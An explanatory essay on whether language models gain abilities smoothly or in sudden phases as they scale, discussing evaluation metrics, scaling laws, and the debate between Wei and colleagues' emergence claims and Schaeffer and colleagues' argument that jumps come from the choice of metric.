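# Do language models improve smoothly or in phases as they grow?

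## What is measured when a language model answers a question

A language model is a computer program that assigns probabilities to text. Developers build one by adjusting a large set of numbers, called parameters, until the program predicts the next piece of text well across a huge collection of documents. A model's size is its number of parameters. Its scale includes its size, the amount of training data, and the amount of computation used in training, which researchers count in single arithmetic operations (FLOP). Models of larger scale do better on most tests.

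On some questions, models seem to improve in steps, understanding part of the question before they can answer it correctly. In *Inverse Scaling*, McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (2023) illustrate this with NeQA, a set of ordinary multiple-choice questions with a "not" inserted to reverse the right answer. Their example is "A beagle is not a type of", with the options "dog" and "pigeon". Smaller models do not seem to cope with the multiple-choice format and answer more or less at random. Larger ones handle the format but miss the "not", and put more of their probability on "dog". McKenzie and colleagues suggest that a still larger model might take in the negation and choose "pigeon".

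A phase here is a range of scale over which models give the same kind of answer. At its boundaries, the kind of answer changes, not just how good the answer is. Without knowing exactly what the researcher measured, it is hard to tell whether answers to the beagle question go through such phases or improve slowly in a way that looks like phases.

### From the next token to a score

Models process text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given a sequence of tokens, a model assigns each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Researchers compute all other measurements from these probabilities or from text that the model generates with them.

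Most answers are longer than one token, so the evaluator has to combine several probabilities. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a small model receives the text "The capital of Denmark is" and that its vocabulary holds "Copenhagen" only in two pieces. The model gives "Copen" a probability of 0.04 and, once "Copen" stands in the text, gives "hagen" 0.90. The probability of the whole answer is the product, 0.036. In practice evaluators add logarithms instead of multiplying, which comes to the same thing. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models*, write the rule for a question x and an answer y of m tokens as

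log P(y | x) = log p(y₀ | x) + log p(y₁ | x, y₀) + … + log p(yₘ₋₁ | x, y₀, …, yₘ₋₂).

For a multiple-choice question, the evaluator computes this number for each option and takes the highest-scoring option as the model's answer. Accuracy is the share of questions for which that option is correct. If the same small model gives "London", a single token, a probability of 0.06, then "London" scores higher than "Copenhagen" and the evaluator marks the question wrong.

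Choosing the answer with the highest probability favours short answers, because each additional token multiplies the probability by a number below one. Many evaluators therefore divide the logarithm of the probability by the number of tokens in the answer. "Copenhagen" then scores −1.66 per token and "London" −2.81, so the model is now marked right, although its probabilities have not changed.

The way the evaluator poses the question also affects the score, sometimes more than the choice of model does. One method leaves the options out of the prompt and scores the full text of each as a continuation of the question. Another lists the options beside letters and scores only the letters, so the model must also match its answer to a label. Biderman and colleagues tried both on the harder part of ARC, a collection of science questions nearly all of which have four options. Falcon-7B, an open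 seven-billion-parameter model, scored 40.2% by the first method and 25.9% by the second, which is about what guessing yields. Mixtral-8x7B, a stronger model, scored 56.7% by the first and 81.3% by the second. A reader who saw only the letter scores would think Falcon-7B had almost none of the relevant knowledge, although much of its difficulty was with the format.

Qian, Samuel and colleagues (2026) found a similar dependence on scale in *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?*, which compared evaluation methods on 26 models of two billion parameters and three larger ones. Scoring the answer texts was more informative for the small models, while the letter format became more competitive for the large ones. Part of any jump in scores on a lettered test may therefore come from models getting better at the format in general.

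When the model has to write its answer, evaluators often use exact match, which gives credit only if the whole answer equals the reference answer. Usually the model writes the most probable token at each step, so "Copenhagen" earns credit only if "Copen" is the most probable token in the vocabulary at the first step and "hagen" is at the second. In the invented case, "London" is more probable than "Copen", so the answer fails. A ten-token answer with nine tokens right scores zero, as does one with none right.

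### Loss on the correct answer

Accuracy and exact match record only the model's top answer. As Qian and colleagues point out, a model whose probability for the right answer rises steadily gains no accuracy until that answer becomes the most probable. To measure the improvement before that point, researchers use the loss on the correct answer, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives it. A lower loss is better, and a model that put all its probability on the correct answer would have a loss of zero. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) gives a reason to prefer the loss in such cases, which is that it can distinguish between two wrong answers when one is closer to correct in probability.

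This measure has two versions, which can give conflicting results. The plain version uses the probability of the correct answer among everything the model might have written. For "Copenhagen" that is 0.036, which gives a loss of 3.32 with natural logarithms. The other version uses the normalised answer probability, which is the correct option's probability divided by the total for all the options offered. Here that is 0.036 / (0.036 + 0.06), or 0.375, which gives a loss of 0.98. McKenzie and colleagues used the normalised version for ten of the eleven tasks that won prizes in their contest.

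A somewhat larger model might have learned that the name of a capital belongs in the gap, but not which one. Suppose it gives "Copenhagen" a probability of 0.072 and "London" 0.288. The plain loss improves from 3.32 to 2.63, but the normalised loss worsens from 0.98 to 1.61 because the probability of the wrong option has risen faster than that of the right one. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) trace much of the difficulty of predicting multiple-choice scores to the need to know how probability changes on a few particular wrong options as well as on the right one. A claim that "the loss" fell smoothly on some task is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which loss was measured.

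### Pretraining loss and the power law

Pretraining loss is the model's average loss per token in predicting general text. There are no questions or options in it. The evaluator runs the model over documents that the developers kept out of training, takes the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to each token that actually came next, and averages. (Some papers report perplexity instead, which is the exponential of this average.)

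This number behaves with unusual regularity. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion, leaving out of the count the parameters that encode the vocabulary, on up to 23 billion tokens of web text. When data and training time were not the bottleneck, the loss L followed a power law in the number of parameters N:

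L(N) = (N_c / N)^0.076, with N_c about 8.8 × 10¹³.

Each doubling of the parameters multiplies the loss by about 0.95. By the same formula, halving the loss would take roughly nine thousand times as many parameters. Kaplan and colleagues found laws of the same form for the amount of data, with an exponent of 0.095, and for compute, with an exponent of about 0.050. Each law is a straight line on a plot with logarithmic axes.

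The line cannot continue forever, because text is never perfectly predictable. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, therefore adds a floor to the law, L(C) = L∞ + A·C^(−α), where C is parameters, data or compute and L∞ is the loss that no amount of scaling removes. It also warns that the slope differs between experimental regimes, so the law is a local empirical model rather than a universal theorem. *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025) says there is no settled explanation for why the loss follows a power law, and proposes one. The regularity has still held up well in practice. Jason Wei reports in the essay *Some intuitions about large language models* that the loss of GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, was predictable from smaller models that used as little as a ten-thousandth of its compute.

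If a language model's loss falls by a few percent with each doubling of compute, why would its score on a single task stay at chance over several orders of magnitude of compute and then suddenly climb?

Wei's essay explains how the pretraining loss can follow a smooth power law even if performance on particular tasks changes suddenly. The loss is in effect a weighted average over a huge number of small tasks, such as grammar, factual recall, arithmetic and comma placement. If each task has a weight of 10⁻¹⁰, as in his illustration, the loss on one task could drop suddenly from 4 to 0 and the total would fall by only 4 × 10⁻¹⁰, too little to see on a plot. But the power law gives no reason to expect sudden changes, and anyone who claims one has occurred still needs to explain why that task departs from the average.

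### Two paths to the same answer

The beagle question shows how much we can miss by looking only at whether an answer changes from wrong to right. The numbers in the table are invented answer probabilities, normalised so that "pigeon" and "dog" sum to 1.

| Path | Model | Probability of "pigeon" | Loss on the correct answer | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual | Small | 0.30 | 1.20 | Wrong |
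| Gradual | Medium | 0.45 | 0.80 | Wrong |
| Gradual | Large | 0.55 | 0.60 | Right |
| Detour | Small | 0.50 | 0.69 | Tie |
| Detour | Medium | 0.20 | 1.61 | Wrong |
| Detour | Large | 0.90 | 0.11 | Right |

On the gradual path, the loss falls at every step. The answer changes from wrong to right between the medium and the large model only because the probability of "pigeon" crosses one half there. That probability rises by 0.10 over this step, less than the 0.15 it rose over the previous step, where the answer stayed wrong. The change to a correct answer is therefore a result of the scoring rule's cutoff, not a new phase in the model.

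In the detour case, the small model splits its probability evenly, as if guessing, so its loss is 0.69, the natural logarithm of two. The medium model strongly favours "dog", and its loss more than doubles, presumably because it has learned what a beagle is but still does not account for the "not". The large model favours the correct answer.

Someone who sees only whether each answer is right or wrong cannot tell these histories apart. If the scorer breaks the small model's tie in favour of "dog", both paths are scored wrong, wrong, right. Asking more questions does not necessarily help. If the small model on the detour had given "pigeon" a probability of 0.49 instead of 0.50, and a thousand similar questions had all gone the same way, accuracy would be 0%, 0%, 100% on both paths.

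In real sets of questions, small models usually give the correct answer a probability above one half on some questions and below one half on the rest, so their accuracy is around 50%. If accuracy falls well below that as models grow, it is a fair sign that they have come to misread the questions. But accuracy does not distinguish a medium model that gives the correct answer a probability of 0.45, and is close to answering correctly, from one that gives it 0.20 and has been moving away from the correct answer.

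A loss that rises as the models grow distinguishes the detour from the gradual path. A high loss alone does not, since the first two models on the gradual path also have losses above 0.69 and so also favour "dog". Outside researchers often cannot check this on commercial models because, as Biderman and colleagues note, many of the companies' interfaces do not expose the probabilities.

Researchers have explained sudden jumps in task scores in four main ways. Wei and colleagues hold that some abilities are emergent, meaning absent in smaller models and present in larger ones, so models improve in phases. Critics reply that the metric makes steady gains look like a jump. Others agree that there is a threshold but define it by pretraining loss rather than model size. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) plots task scores against that loss and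 finds a tipping point. McKenzie and colleagues describe a stage in which models misread the task and competently perform an easier one that resembles it. The disagreement is mainly about what the loss on the correct answer shows, whether a single model changes suddenly during training, and whether anyone can forecast a jump from smaller models.

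## The case that abilities arrive in phases

The argument that growth in quantity can produce a change in kind comes from physics. In *More Is Different*, Anderson (1972) accepted that all matter obeys the same basic laws, but denied that anyone could work out from those laws how large systems behave. He argued that new properties appear at each level of complexity and need research of their own.

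One of Anderson's examples is a series of molecules. Ammonia is a pyramid with a nitrogen atom at the tip, and the nitrogen passes through the base and back about 3 × 10¹⁰ times a second, so the molecule has no lasting orientation. Hydrogen phosphide, which is twice as heavy, turns inside out at a tenth of that rate. Phosphorus trifluoride is heavier still, and nobody has observed it inverting at a measurable rate. A sugar molecule of about 40 atoms never inverts, so chemists can treat its handedness as a fixed property. The same laws apply throughout and the rate falls without a jump, yet the change by the end of the series is one of kind, and chemists need a different description. Anderson also describes mathematically sharp phase transitions, but only in the limit of infinitely large systems.

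Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher, applied the essay to AI in *Future ML Systems Will Be Qualitatively Different* (2022). He used "emergence" for any qualitative change that comes from an increase in scale, and "phase transition" only where the change is sharp. Uranium, for example, starts a nuclear reaction only when there is a large, dense mass of it. Among language models, he pointed to translation by GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model family. Its score on BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation, rose from about 5 to 25 between 100 million and 400 million parameters. BLEU gives partial credit, so all-or-nothing scoring cannot explain the rise. Steinhardt concluded that people who forecast by extending trends should expect the trends to break, though he acknowledged in a footnote that he had probably picked his examples selectively.

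### The curves of 2022

Wei and colleagues turned this idea into a definition that researchers could apply to test scores. They call an ability emergent if it appears only in larger models and could not have been predicted by extending the trend from smaller ones. On a plot, performance stays near random guessing up to some critical scale and then climbs well above it. They call this pattern a phase transition, so they reserve "emergence" for the sharp cases that Steinhardt had kept separate.

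Their paper surveys published results, mainly for five model families: GPT-3, Google's LaMDA and PaLM, and DeepMind's Gopher and Chinchilla. Most of the tests use few-shot prompting, in which the evaluator puts a few solved examples before the new question and doesn't change the model's parameters.

When models were tested on adding and subtracting three-digit numbers and multiplying two-digit numbers, their scores stayed close to zero over several orders of magnitude of training compute. Scores rose above this level at about 2 × 10²² FLOP for GPT-3, with 13 billion parameters, and at about 10²³ FLOP for LaMDA, with 68 billion. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice tests in 57 subjects from history to law, GPT-3, Gopher and Chinchilla models with around ten billion parameters or fewer did no better than guessing. The largest model in each family, trained with 3 to 5 × 10²³ FLOP, did far better.

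The best single example for this view is Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 and Chinchilla did no better than chance on it, even at their largest sizes. GPT-3's developers suspected that the cause was the model's design, which processes text in only one direction, and suggested training an equally large model that works in both. PaLM kept the one-directional design and still rose above chance at 540 billion parameters and 2.5 × 10²⁴ training FLOP, which showed that greater scale was enough without the change in design.

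Some techniques for improving a model's performance also helped only above a certain scale. Asking LaMDA to write out its reasoning before answering worked no better than asking for the answer directly until training compute reached about 10²³ FLOP. Fine-tuning on tasks phrased as instructions made models with eight billion parameters or fewer worse at new tasks, but improved models with about 100 billion.

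The strength of this evidence depends on how closely spaced the models on each curve are. The table compares the largest model that scored near chance with the next larger model in its family, and gives the ratio of their training compute, calculated from the figures Wei and colleagues list.

| Test | Family | Last model near chance | Next model | Increase in compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | GPT-3 | 6.7 billion | 13 billion | 1.9 times |
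| Arithmetic | LaMDA | 29 billion | 68 billion | 5 times |
| MMLU | GPT-3 | 13 billion | 175 billion | 14 times |
| MMLU | Gopher | 7.1 billion | 280 billion | 43 times |
| MMLU | Chinchilla | 7.1 billion | 70 billion | 66 times |
| Word in Context | PaLM | 62 billion | 540 billion | 9 times |

Chinchilla's whole rise on MMLU falls between two models that differ 66-fold in compute, so the plot would look the same whether the score climbed steadily or jumped partway. The arithmetic curves are better evidence, especially LaMDA's, which covers 13 model sizes. But even they don't show exactly where the jump occurs. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, a survey by Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), reports that on three-digit addition alone, GPT-3 scored 1% with about six billion parameters, 8% with 13 billion and 80% with 175 billion. Wei and colleagues say the ability emerges at the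 13-billion-parameter model, but that model still got more than nine in ten sums wrong, and most of the improvement came between it and the model 14 times its size.

### Scoring how sudden a rise is

Calling a curve sudden is a matter of judgement unless someone defines a measure. The researchers behind BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 language-model tests from many contributors, proposed two. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, restate them. Let y₁, y₂, … be the scores of a series of models from smallest to largest. Then

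linearity L = I(y) / √(mean of (yᵢ₊₁ − yᵢ)²)

breakthroughness B = I(y) / √(median of (yᵢ₊₁ − yᵢ)²).

I(y), the total improvement, is the highest score minus the lowest, with a minus sign if the highest belongs to a smaller model than the lowest does. L and B both divide I(y) by a typical step in score between neighbouring models, based on the mean of the squared steps for L and their median for B. One large step raises the mean a great deal but hardly changes the median, so a sudden rise lowers L and raises B.

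Two invented series of six models, each going from 0% to 80%, show the effect.

| Series | Scores (%) | Steps | L | B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 0, 16, 32, 48, 64, 80 | 16, 16, 16, 16, 16 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Sudden | 0, 1, 3, 4, 7, 80 | 1, 2, 1, 3, 73 | 2.4 | 40 |

In the sudden series, the squared steps are 1, 4, 1, 9 and 5,329. Their mean is 1,068.8, which has a square root of 32.7, so the score using the mean is 80 / 32.7, or 2.4. Their median is 4, which has a square root of 2, so the score using the median is 80 / 2, or 40. In the steady series, every step is 16, so both scores are 80 / 16, or 5.

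These scores need a fair number of models to work. If the analyst drops the second and fourth models from the sudden series, leaving 0, 3, 7 and 80, the breakthroughness falls from 40 to 20, although the remaining scores are unchanged. With only three models, as in the PaLM family, there are two steps, and the median of two numbers is their mean, so L and B are always equal, whether performance jumps or climbs steadily.

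There is also no agreed value above which a rise counts as a jump. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, who trace the jumps to the choice of metric, required a score of this kind to exceed 100. Accuracy cannot rise by more than 100 points, so passing this test requires at least half of the steps to be smaller than one point. Berti and colleagues object that this is too strict and would also accept scores between 20 and 100. They also give the example of four models with results of 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%, which looks to them like a discontinuity even though its score is only 8.5. Their objection is reasonable, because the sudden series above would fail the test too. Their example is weaker, because the results double across the first three models, and a forecaster who extended that pattern would have expected a large gain from the fourth, though not a result as high as 90%.

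### Sorting the BIG-Bench tasks

Wei and colleagues classified all 210 BIG-Bench tasks to find out how common jumps are. They listed 67 tasks, about a third, that stayed near chance and then jumped, 58 that improved smoothly, and 45 on which no model beat chance. The other 40 fitted none of these groups, some because they had too few questions and five because scores got worse with scale. Of the 67 jumps, 25 appeared with GPT-3 or LaMDA and 42 only with PaLM.

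Two co-authors looked at the curves together, rather than using the breakthroughness score, and labelled a task emergent only when both were confident. They chose this procedure because any rule for "near-random" would also have involved a subjective choice, and they published the lists so that others could check them.

Some of the labels are open to dispute. The list of smooth tasks includes identifying chemical elements, but Berti and colleagues report that the BIG-Bench researchers singled out that task for its high breakthroughness. TruthfulQA, a test built from questions that invite common falsehoods, is one of the paper's eight main examples of emergence because Gopher went from chance to more than 20% above it at 280 billion parameters. But in the BIG-Bench lists, TruthfulQA is among the tasks on which models beat chance but do not improve with scale. Both results may be right, since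 they come from different models, but in that case the jump does not depend on the task alone.

The tasks that jumped have little in common. Analogical reasoning, word senses, truthfulness, social reasoning and emotional understanding had the highest shares of tasks that jumped. Arithmetic and mathematics had relatively low shares, which surprised Wei and colleagues, since some of the earliest examples of jumps came from arithmetic. Several simple arithmetic tasks improved smoothly. If jumps came mainly from problems that need many steps of reasoning, those problems should be more common among the tasks that jumped than among those that improved smoothly.

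### Why there might be a threshold

Wei and colleagues admit that there are few compelling explanations and offer two intuitions, one of which concerns depth. All the models discussed here are transformers, which process text through a stack of layers. Each layer can do only a limited amount of work on the output of the layer below. If a problem takes l steps, each of which depends on the result of the one before, the number of layers must grow at least in proportion to l. A model with too few layers can't reach the answer, however wide its layers are.

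The argument fits one of their results well. A model that writes down intermediate results runs through its layers again for each token it writes, so it should need fewer layers. When LaMDA was fine-tuned to write such steps, they began to help with eight-digit addition at only 40 million parameters. But the depth argument on its own predicts a clean threshold only when all the questions need the same number of steps. On a test that mixes short and long problems, scores should rise in many small stages as models get deeper. Depth also doesn't explain why written reasoning helped LaMDA with word problems only from 68 billion parameters on.

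Zhao and colleagues tested the idea on small transformers. They trained 250 models of each size to count upwards from one number to another in sequences of up to 30 numbers, then tested them on sequences of 60. The one-layer models were almost perfect at the lengths they had trained on, but all of them failed at 60, whatever their width. On a second task, adding long numbers, successful models appeared abruptly when the depth increased from two layers to three. This is good evidence that some skills require a minimum capacity. But a scaling curve can overestimate that minimum, because most training runs succeeded only at sizes well above it.

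The other intuition is that more parameters can store more facts, which should help with tests of knowledge such as MMLU. This suggests a gradual gain, but Gu and colleagues (2025), whose experiments Berti and colleagues describe, found a reason it might be sudden. They mixed a small set of synthetic biographies into a large body of web text and varied both the share of biographies and the size of the model. Below a critical share, a model memorised almost nothing from the biographies, even after each fact had appeared thousands of times. There was a similar threshold in model size. They explain this by treating the model as having a limited capacity to divide among its sources. When capacity is scarce, web text is the better use of it, so the biographies get none. Both thresholds also appeared in the loss on held-out text, so they do not depend on all-or-nothing scoring.

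### Thresholds that move

If an ability needs a certain scale, models below that scale should not have it. On 14 BIG-Bench tasks, including reading comprehension from a graduate admissions test and question answering in Persian, LaMDA with 137 billion parameters and GPT-3 with 175 billion scored near chance. PaLM with 62 billion scored above chance, despite having fewer parameters and less training compute. Wei and colleagues report this themselves and suggest that PaLM had better data, with more code and more languages, or benefited from design changes such as splitting numbers into digits. Nobody has tested which of these differences mattered, because retraining such a model to test each one would cost too much.

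The threshold for following instructions fell further. Fine-tuning on instructions first seemed to work only from 68 billion parameters, and another group soon got similar behaviour from a model of 11 billion with a different architecture. OpenAI then added training on human feedback, and raters preferred the resulting 1.3-billion-parameter model to much larger ones. On MMLU, where models of ten billion parameters had been guessing in 2022, Zhao and colleagues could experiment on Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 and 1.5 billion that already had some ability. (Small models now train on far more text than those of 2022 did, so the threshold has fallen less in compute than in parameters.)

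Wei and colleagues never claimed that an ability has a fixed threshold, and Steinhardt had already noted that the size needed for translation differed between GPT-2 and GPT-3. Their position still holds after these cases, but in a narrower form. A boundary between phases is specific to one way of training models, and the parameter count at which it falls in one family is a poor guide to where it will fall in the next.

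Whether an ability arrives suddenly or smoothly may vary even between runs of the same training recipe. Researchers usually train one model at each size, but Zhao and colleagues trained hundreds that differed only in their seed, the number that fixes the random choices in training. Some seeds gave scaling curves with a sudden break, and others gave nearly straight ones.

Sun and Wang (2025) analysed 1,186 openly available models on six benchmarks and 4,569 on six harder ones, and found no sharp steps. Scores followed continuous curves with waves and dips on all twelve benchmarks, and declined among the largest models on three of the harder ones. This is strong evidence against a size threshold that holds for all models, but weaker evidence against thresholds within a family. If each family jumps at a different size, the combined curve for thousands of models will still look gradual.

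### Defences since 2025

The view still has defenders, though they don't all make the same claim. *Emergence* (2025), a review that ranges from physics to sociology, stays closest to the original claim. It treats the phase transition in language models as more than a metaphor, on the grounds that Wei and colleagues made the idea rigorous. This gives the 2022 paper too much credit. Physicists can define a phase transition mathematically and derive it for a given system, while Wei and colleagues describe the shape of a curve and leave its cause open.

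Other defenders cite sudden changes during training. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) draws a parallel between the jumps in GPT-3's abilities and discontinuities in miniature models, and *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025) describes emergent abilities as phase transitions during training. Sudden change within one model would make sudden change between models of different sizes more plausible, but would not establish it, because each point on a scaling curve is a separate model at the end of its training.

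In *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, the philosopher Havlík (2025) argues that although every artificial neuron does simple arithmetic, nobody can derive from it what the whole network will be able to do. He attributes this to nonlinearity and extreme sensitivity, citing a finding that changing a single initial weight by about 10⁻¹⁰ can alter the outcome as much as redrawing all of them. He therefore groups neural networks with the weather and other complex systems, and considers the dispute over metrics secondary. This is a good argument for emergence in Anderson's sense, where the whole needs its own description, but it gives little support to the claim that abilities arrive in phases. Sensitivity of this kind explains why two runs differ, but the same sensitive networks also produce the smooth power law in pretraining loss.

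Berti and colleagues give the fullest recent defence of this view. When critics rescored GPT-3's arithmetic by counting wrong tokens, the jumps largely disappeared. Berti and colleagues reply that this method rewards answers that look like the correct one, even if they are numerically far off. A model that writes 2724 for 9724 has only one token wrong but is out by 7,000. That is true, but a model that gets three digits right has still learned more than one that gets none right, which is enough to support the critics' argument. Berti and colleagues' stronger reply is that some jumps persist under continuous measures. Besides the biographies, they cite Zhao and colleagues, who found that runs on the same task fall into separate groups of successes and failures even when scored by loss. Zhao and colleagues draw a more mixed conclusion from this. Each run either acquires the skill or doesn't,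 but the probability of success rises gradually with scale.

Berti and colleagues also accept a stricter standard than a jump in scores, taken from *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025). By this standard, an ability is emergent only if the network's internal organisation has changed so that a simpler description of some mechanism inside it predicts the behaviour without reference to the individual weights. Scores could therefore rise smoothly when an ability is emergent, or jump when it is not. Researchers have begun to identify such mechanisms for a handful of abilities, but most of the 137 that Berti and colleagues count in Wei and colleagues' catalogue remain untested by this standard.

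## The case that sudden jumps come from the metric

A long answer gives a model many chances to go wrong, and this alone can make an ability seem to appear suddenly. janus made this point in a comment on nostalgebraist's essay *larger language models may disappoint you* (2021). Suppose a task takes about 100 tokens and one bad token ruins it. A model that chooses an acceptable token 90% of the time completes the task about three times in 100,000. At 99% per token it succeeds 37% of the time, and at 99.9% it succeeds 90% of the time. A rise of about ten percentage points in the success rate per token therefore takes the model from almost always failing the task to usually completing it.

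In reply, nostalgebraist noted that the argument applies only when scaling moves the per-token success rate through this range. Ordinary prose also takes many steps to write, but its quality improves smoothly, partly because even small models nearly always choose an acceptable next token.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, turned the idea into testable predictions. They treat an emergent ability as a sharp, unpredictable change, and argue that a researcher's choice of metric can produce both features even when the models improve steadily.

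### From a steady loss to a sudden rise

The derivation starts with a family of models that differ in their number of parameters, N. Schaeffer and colleagues assume that the loss per token on the task falls as a power law:

L(N) = (N / c)^α, with c > 0 and α < 0.

This loss is the negative logarithm of the probability p that the model gives to the correct token. Undoing the logarithm gives

p(N) = exp(−L(N)) = exp(−(N / c)^α),

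which climbs smoothly towards 1 as the models grow. Now suppose that the answer is n tokens long. If the model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others, then

exact match ≈ pⁿ

expected wrong tokens ≈ n(1 − p).

The second formula approximates what Schaeffer and colleagues call token edit distance, the number of tokens someone would have to insert, delete or replace to correct the answer. The two scores behave quite differently for a five-token answer.

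| Probability per token | Exact match | Expected wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.03 | 2.5 |
| 0.80 | 0.33 | 1.0 |
| 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.25 |

Suppose an answer has five tokens and a model gets each one right with probability p, independently of the others. When p rises from 0.50 to 0.80, the chance of an exact match rises by about 0.30. When p rises by half as much, from 0.80 to 0.95, that chance rises by more than 0.4. The expected number of wrong tokens falls by 1.5 and then by 0.75, in proportion to the change in p.

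Schaeffer and colleagues admit in a footnote that tokens are not really independent. The formula also uses a single p for every token of every question, which can change the predicted accuracy a good deal. Suppose the model never makes a mistake on half the questions and gets each token right with probability 0.60 on the other half. The average is still 0.80, but the model answers 54% of the questions correctly instead of 33%. When difficulty is uneven, the model therefore answers some questions correctly at smaller sizes, and its accuracy rises over a wider range of sizes.

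Substituting the loss into the first formula gives exp(−nL), so multiplying the answer length n by five has the same effect as multiplying the loss per token L by five. Under a power law, a model with five times the loss is smaller by a fixed factor. On a plot with a logarithmic size axis, the curve for a five-token answer is therefore the one-token curve shifted to the right, and is no steeper. The longer answer matters because it moves the flat stretch near zero into the range of sizes that researchers test.

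How steeply exact match rises with model size depends only on the exponent α. With the exponent of 0.076 that Kaplan and colleagues found for general text, a tenfold increase in size would never raise exact match by more than about six percentage points, a much slower climb than the curves of 2022 show. Compounding can therefore explain the jumps only if the loss on tasks where scores jump falls much faster with size than the loss on general text.

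The three-digit addition scores that Berti and colleagues quote for GPT-3, 1%, 8% and 80% at 6.7, 13 and 175 billion parameters, give an idea of how much faster. If exact match equals the probability of the whole answer, the losses on the whole answer are 4.61, 2.53 and 0.22. A power law through the two smaller models has an exponent of about 0.9, and extending it to 175 billion parameters gives a score of 79%. (The 1% is a rounded figure. A true value of 0.5% would give 87%, and one of 1.5% would give 71%.)

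Three points fitted in hindsight prove little, but they show that a jump from 8% to 80% is compatible with a smooth curve. With an exponent of 0.9, the loss on addition nearly halves each time model size doubles. That exponent is about twelve times the one for general text, and the derivation doesn't explain why improvement is so fast.

### Cutoffs, small tests and missing models

Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of this argument. They accepted that exact match could hide gradual gains on long answers, but pointed out that jumps also occur on classification tasks, where errors don't compound because the model only chooses an option.

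Schaeffer and colleagues attribute the jumps in multiple-choice accuracy to a discontinuity in the scoring. Exact match is nonlinear in p but continuous, whereas a multiple-choice question earns nothing until the correct option becomes the most probable, and full credit from then on. The Windows on Theory blog post *Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023) compares this to an athlete learning to clear a one-metre hurdle. The height of the athlete's jump increases steadily with training, but the chance of clearing the hurdle rises abruptly.

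The questions on a test can differ in difficulty, though. *From Approximation to Emergence* accordingly defines accuracy at a given scale as the probability that an underlying score exceeds a threshold. Suppose that the model's score rises by one unit for each tenfold increase in scale and that the questions' thresholds follow a bell curve. If the standard deviation of the thresholds is 0.1 units, accuracy rises from 2% to 98% over a 2.5-fold increase in scale, but if it is one unit, the same rise takes a 10,000-fold increase. A cutoff on each question therefore produces a sudden rise on the whole test only if the questions are about equally hard for the model.

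Schaeffer and colleagues remove the cutoff by using the Brier score. For a question with two options, this is the squared difference between 1 and the probability of the correct option, so lower is better. On the gradual path in the beagle example, the probability of "pigeon" rises from 0.30 to 0.45 to 0.55, and the Brier score falls from 0.49 to 0.30 to 0.20, with no break where the answer becomes right.

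A test with too few questions can also hide early progress. If a model gets each token right with probability 0.2, it gets a five-token answer right about once in 3,000 attempts. On a test of 100 questions, it has a 97% chance of scoring zero. On 10,000 questions, it should succeed about three times. Evaluators need more questions when answers are longer to tell a very low success rate from zero.

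Schaeffer and colleagues add that researchers have often tested too few large models. A gradual rise looks like a jump if the plot has no points along the slope.

### Rescoring GPT-3's arithmetic

GPT-3 was a good test case for these ideas because its arithmetic was a leading example of emergence and the public could query the models. Schaeffer and colleagues asked the models to multiply pairs of two-digit numbers and add pairs of four-digit numbers, with two solved examples in each prompt. They scored the same answers both by exact match and by token edit distance.

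Performance measured by exact match jumped as models grew when the answer had four or five digits, but performance measured by edit distance improved gradually. As answers got longer, exact match fell geometrically and the number of wrong tokens grew roughly in proportion to length, about as the formulas predict.

The researchers also generated more test questions. On these larger sets, every model, even the smallest, did better than chance by exact match. This bears directly on Wei and colleagues' definition, because an ability that small models show occasionally is not absent from them.

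The evidence that models improve smoothly is weaker than the evidence that the choice of metric affects how sudden the improvement looks. In March 2023, OpenAI's interface offered only four GPT-3 models, with 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. It offered none between the two largest, which differ 26-fold in size, so a sudden change in that range could look just like a steady one. The MMLU curves of 2022 have the same weakness, which counts against confident claims that improvement is either smooth or sudden.

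Berti and colleagues also criticize the plots for using a logarithmic accuracy axis for the larger test sets, which makes a rise from under 10% to nearly 100% at the largest sizes look gentle. They also object that the match between the data and the mathematical model is only "qualitative", with no error bounds or statistical test. The logarithmic axis is defensible, because success rates of one in a thousand would be invisible on a linear one, and the mathematical model predicts a large rise in exact match. The lack of a statistical test is a more serious fault, because the paper claims the improvement is predictable.

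### The metrics that produce jumps

Most of the other models in the emergence literature were closed to outsiders, so Schaeffer and colleagues turned to published BIG-Bench results. They reasoned that a real change in a model should show up under any reasonable metric, while an artefact of scoring should appear under only a few. Using the breakthroughness score with their cutoff of 100, they found possible jumps under at most five of the benchmark's 39 preferred metrics. The jumps that Jason Wei had labelled by hand appeared under four metrics, with more than 92% under multiple-choice accuracy or exact match.

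That percentage means little unless we know what share of BIG-Bench tasks used those two metrics. If nine in ten did, we would expect to find about nine in ten of the jumps there even if the metrics didn't cause them. Schaeffer and colleagues answer that BIG-Bench often scores a single task by several metrics, and that the other metrics did not show jumps. This is a better argument, although the strict cutoff made jumps harder to find under every metric.

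Schaeffer and colleagues ran a more direct test on LaMDA, whose outputs were available through BIG-Bench. They took tasks on which LaMDA's multiple-choice accuracy jumped and rescored them with the Brier score, and the jumps disappeared. But Berti and colleagues count only three such tasks, and say that one of them, on Swahili and English proverbs, did not jump under the original metric either. The remaining two tasks show that the metric can cause a jump, but they are too few to show how often it does.

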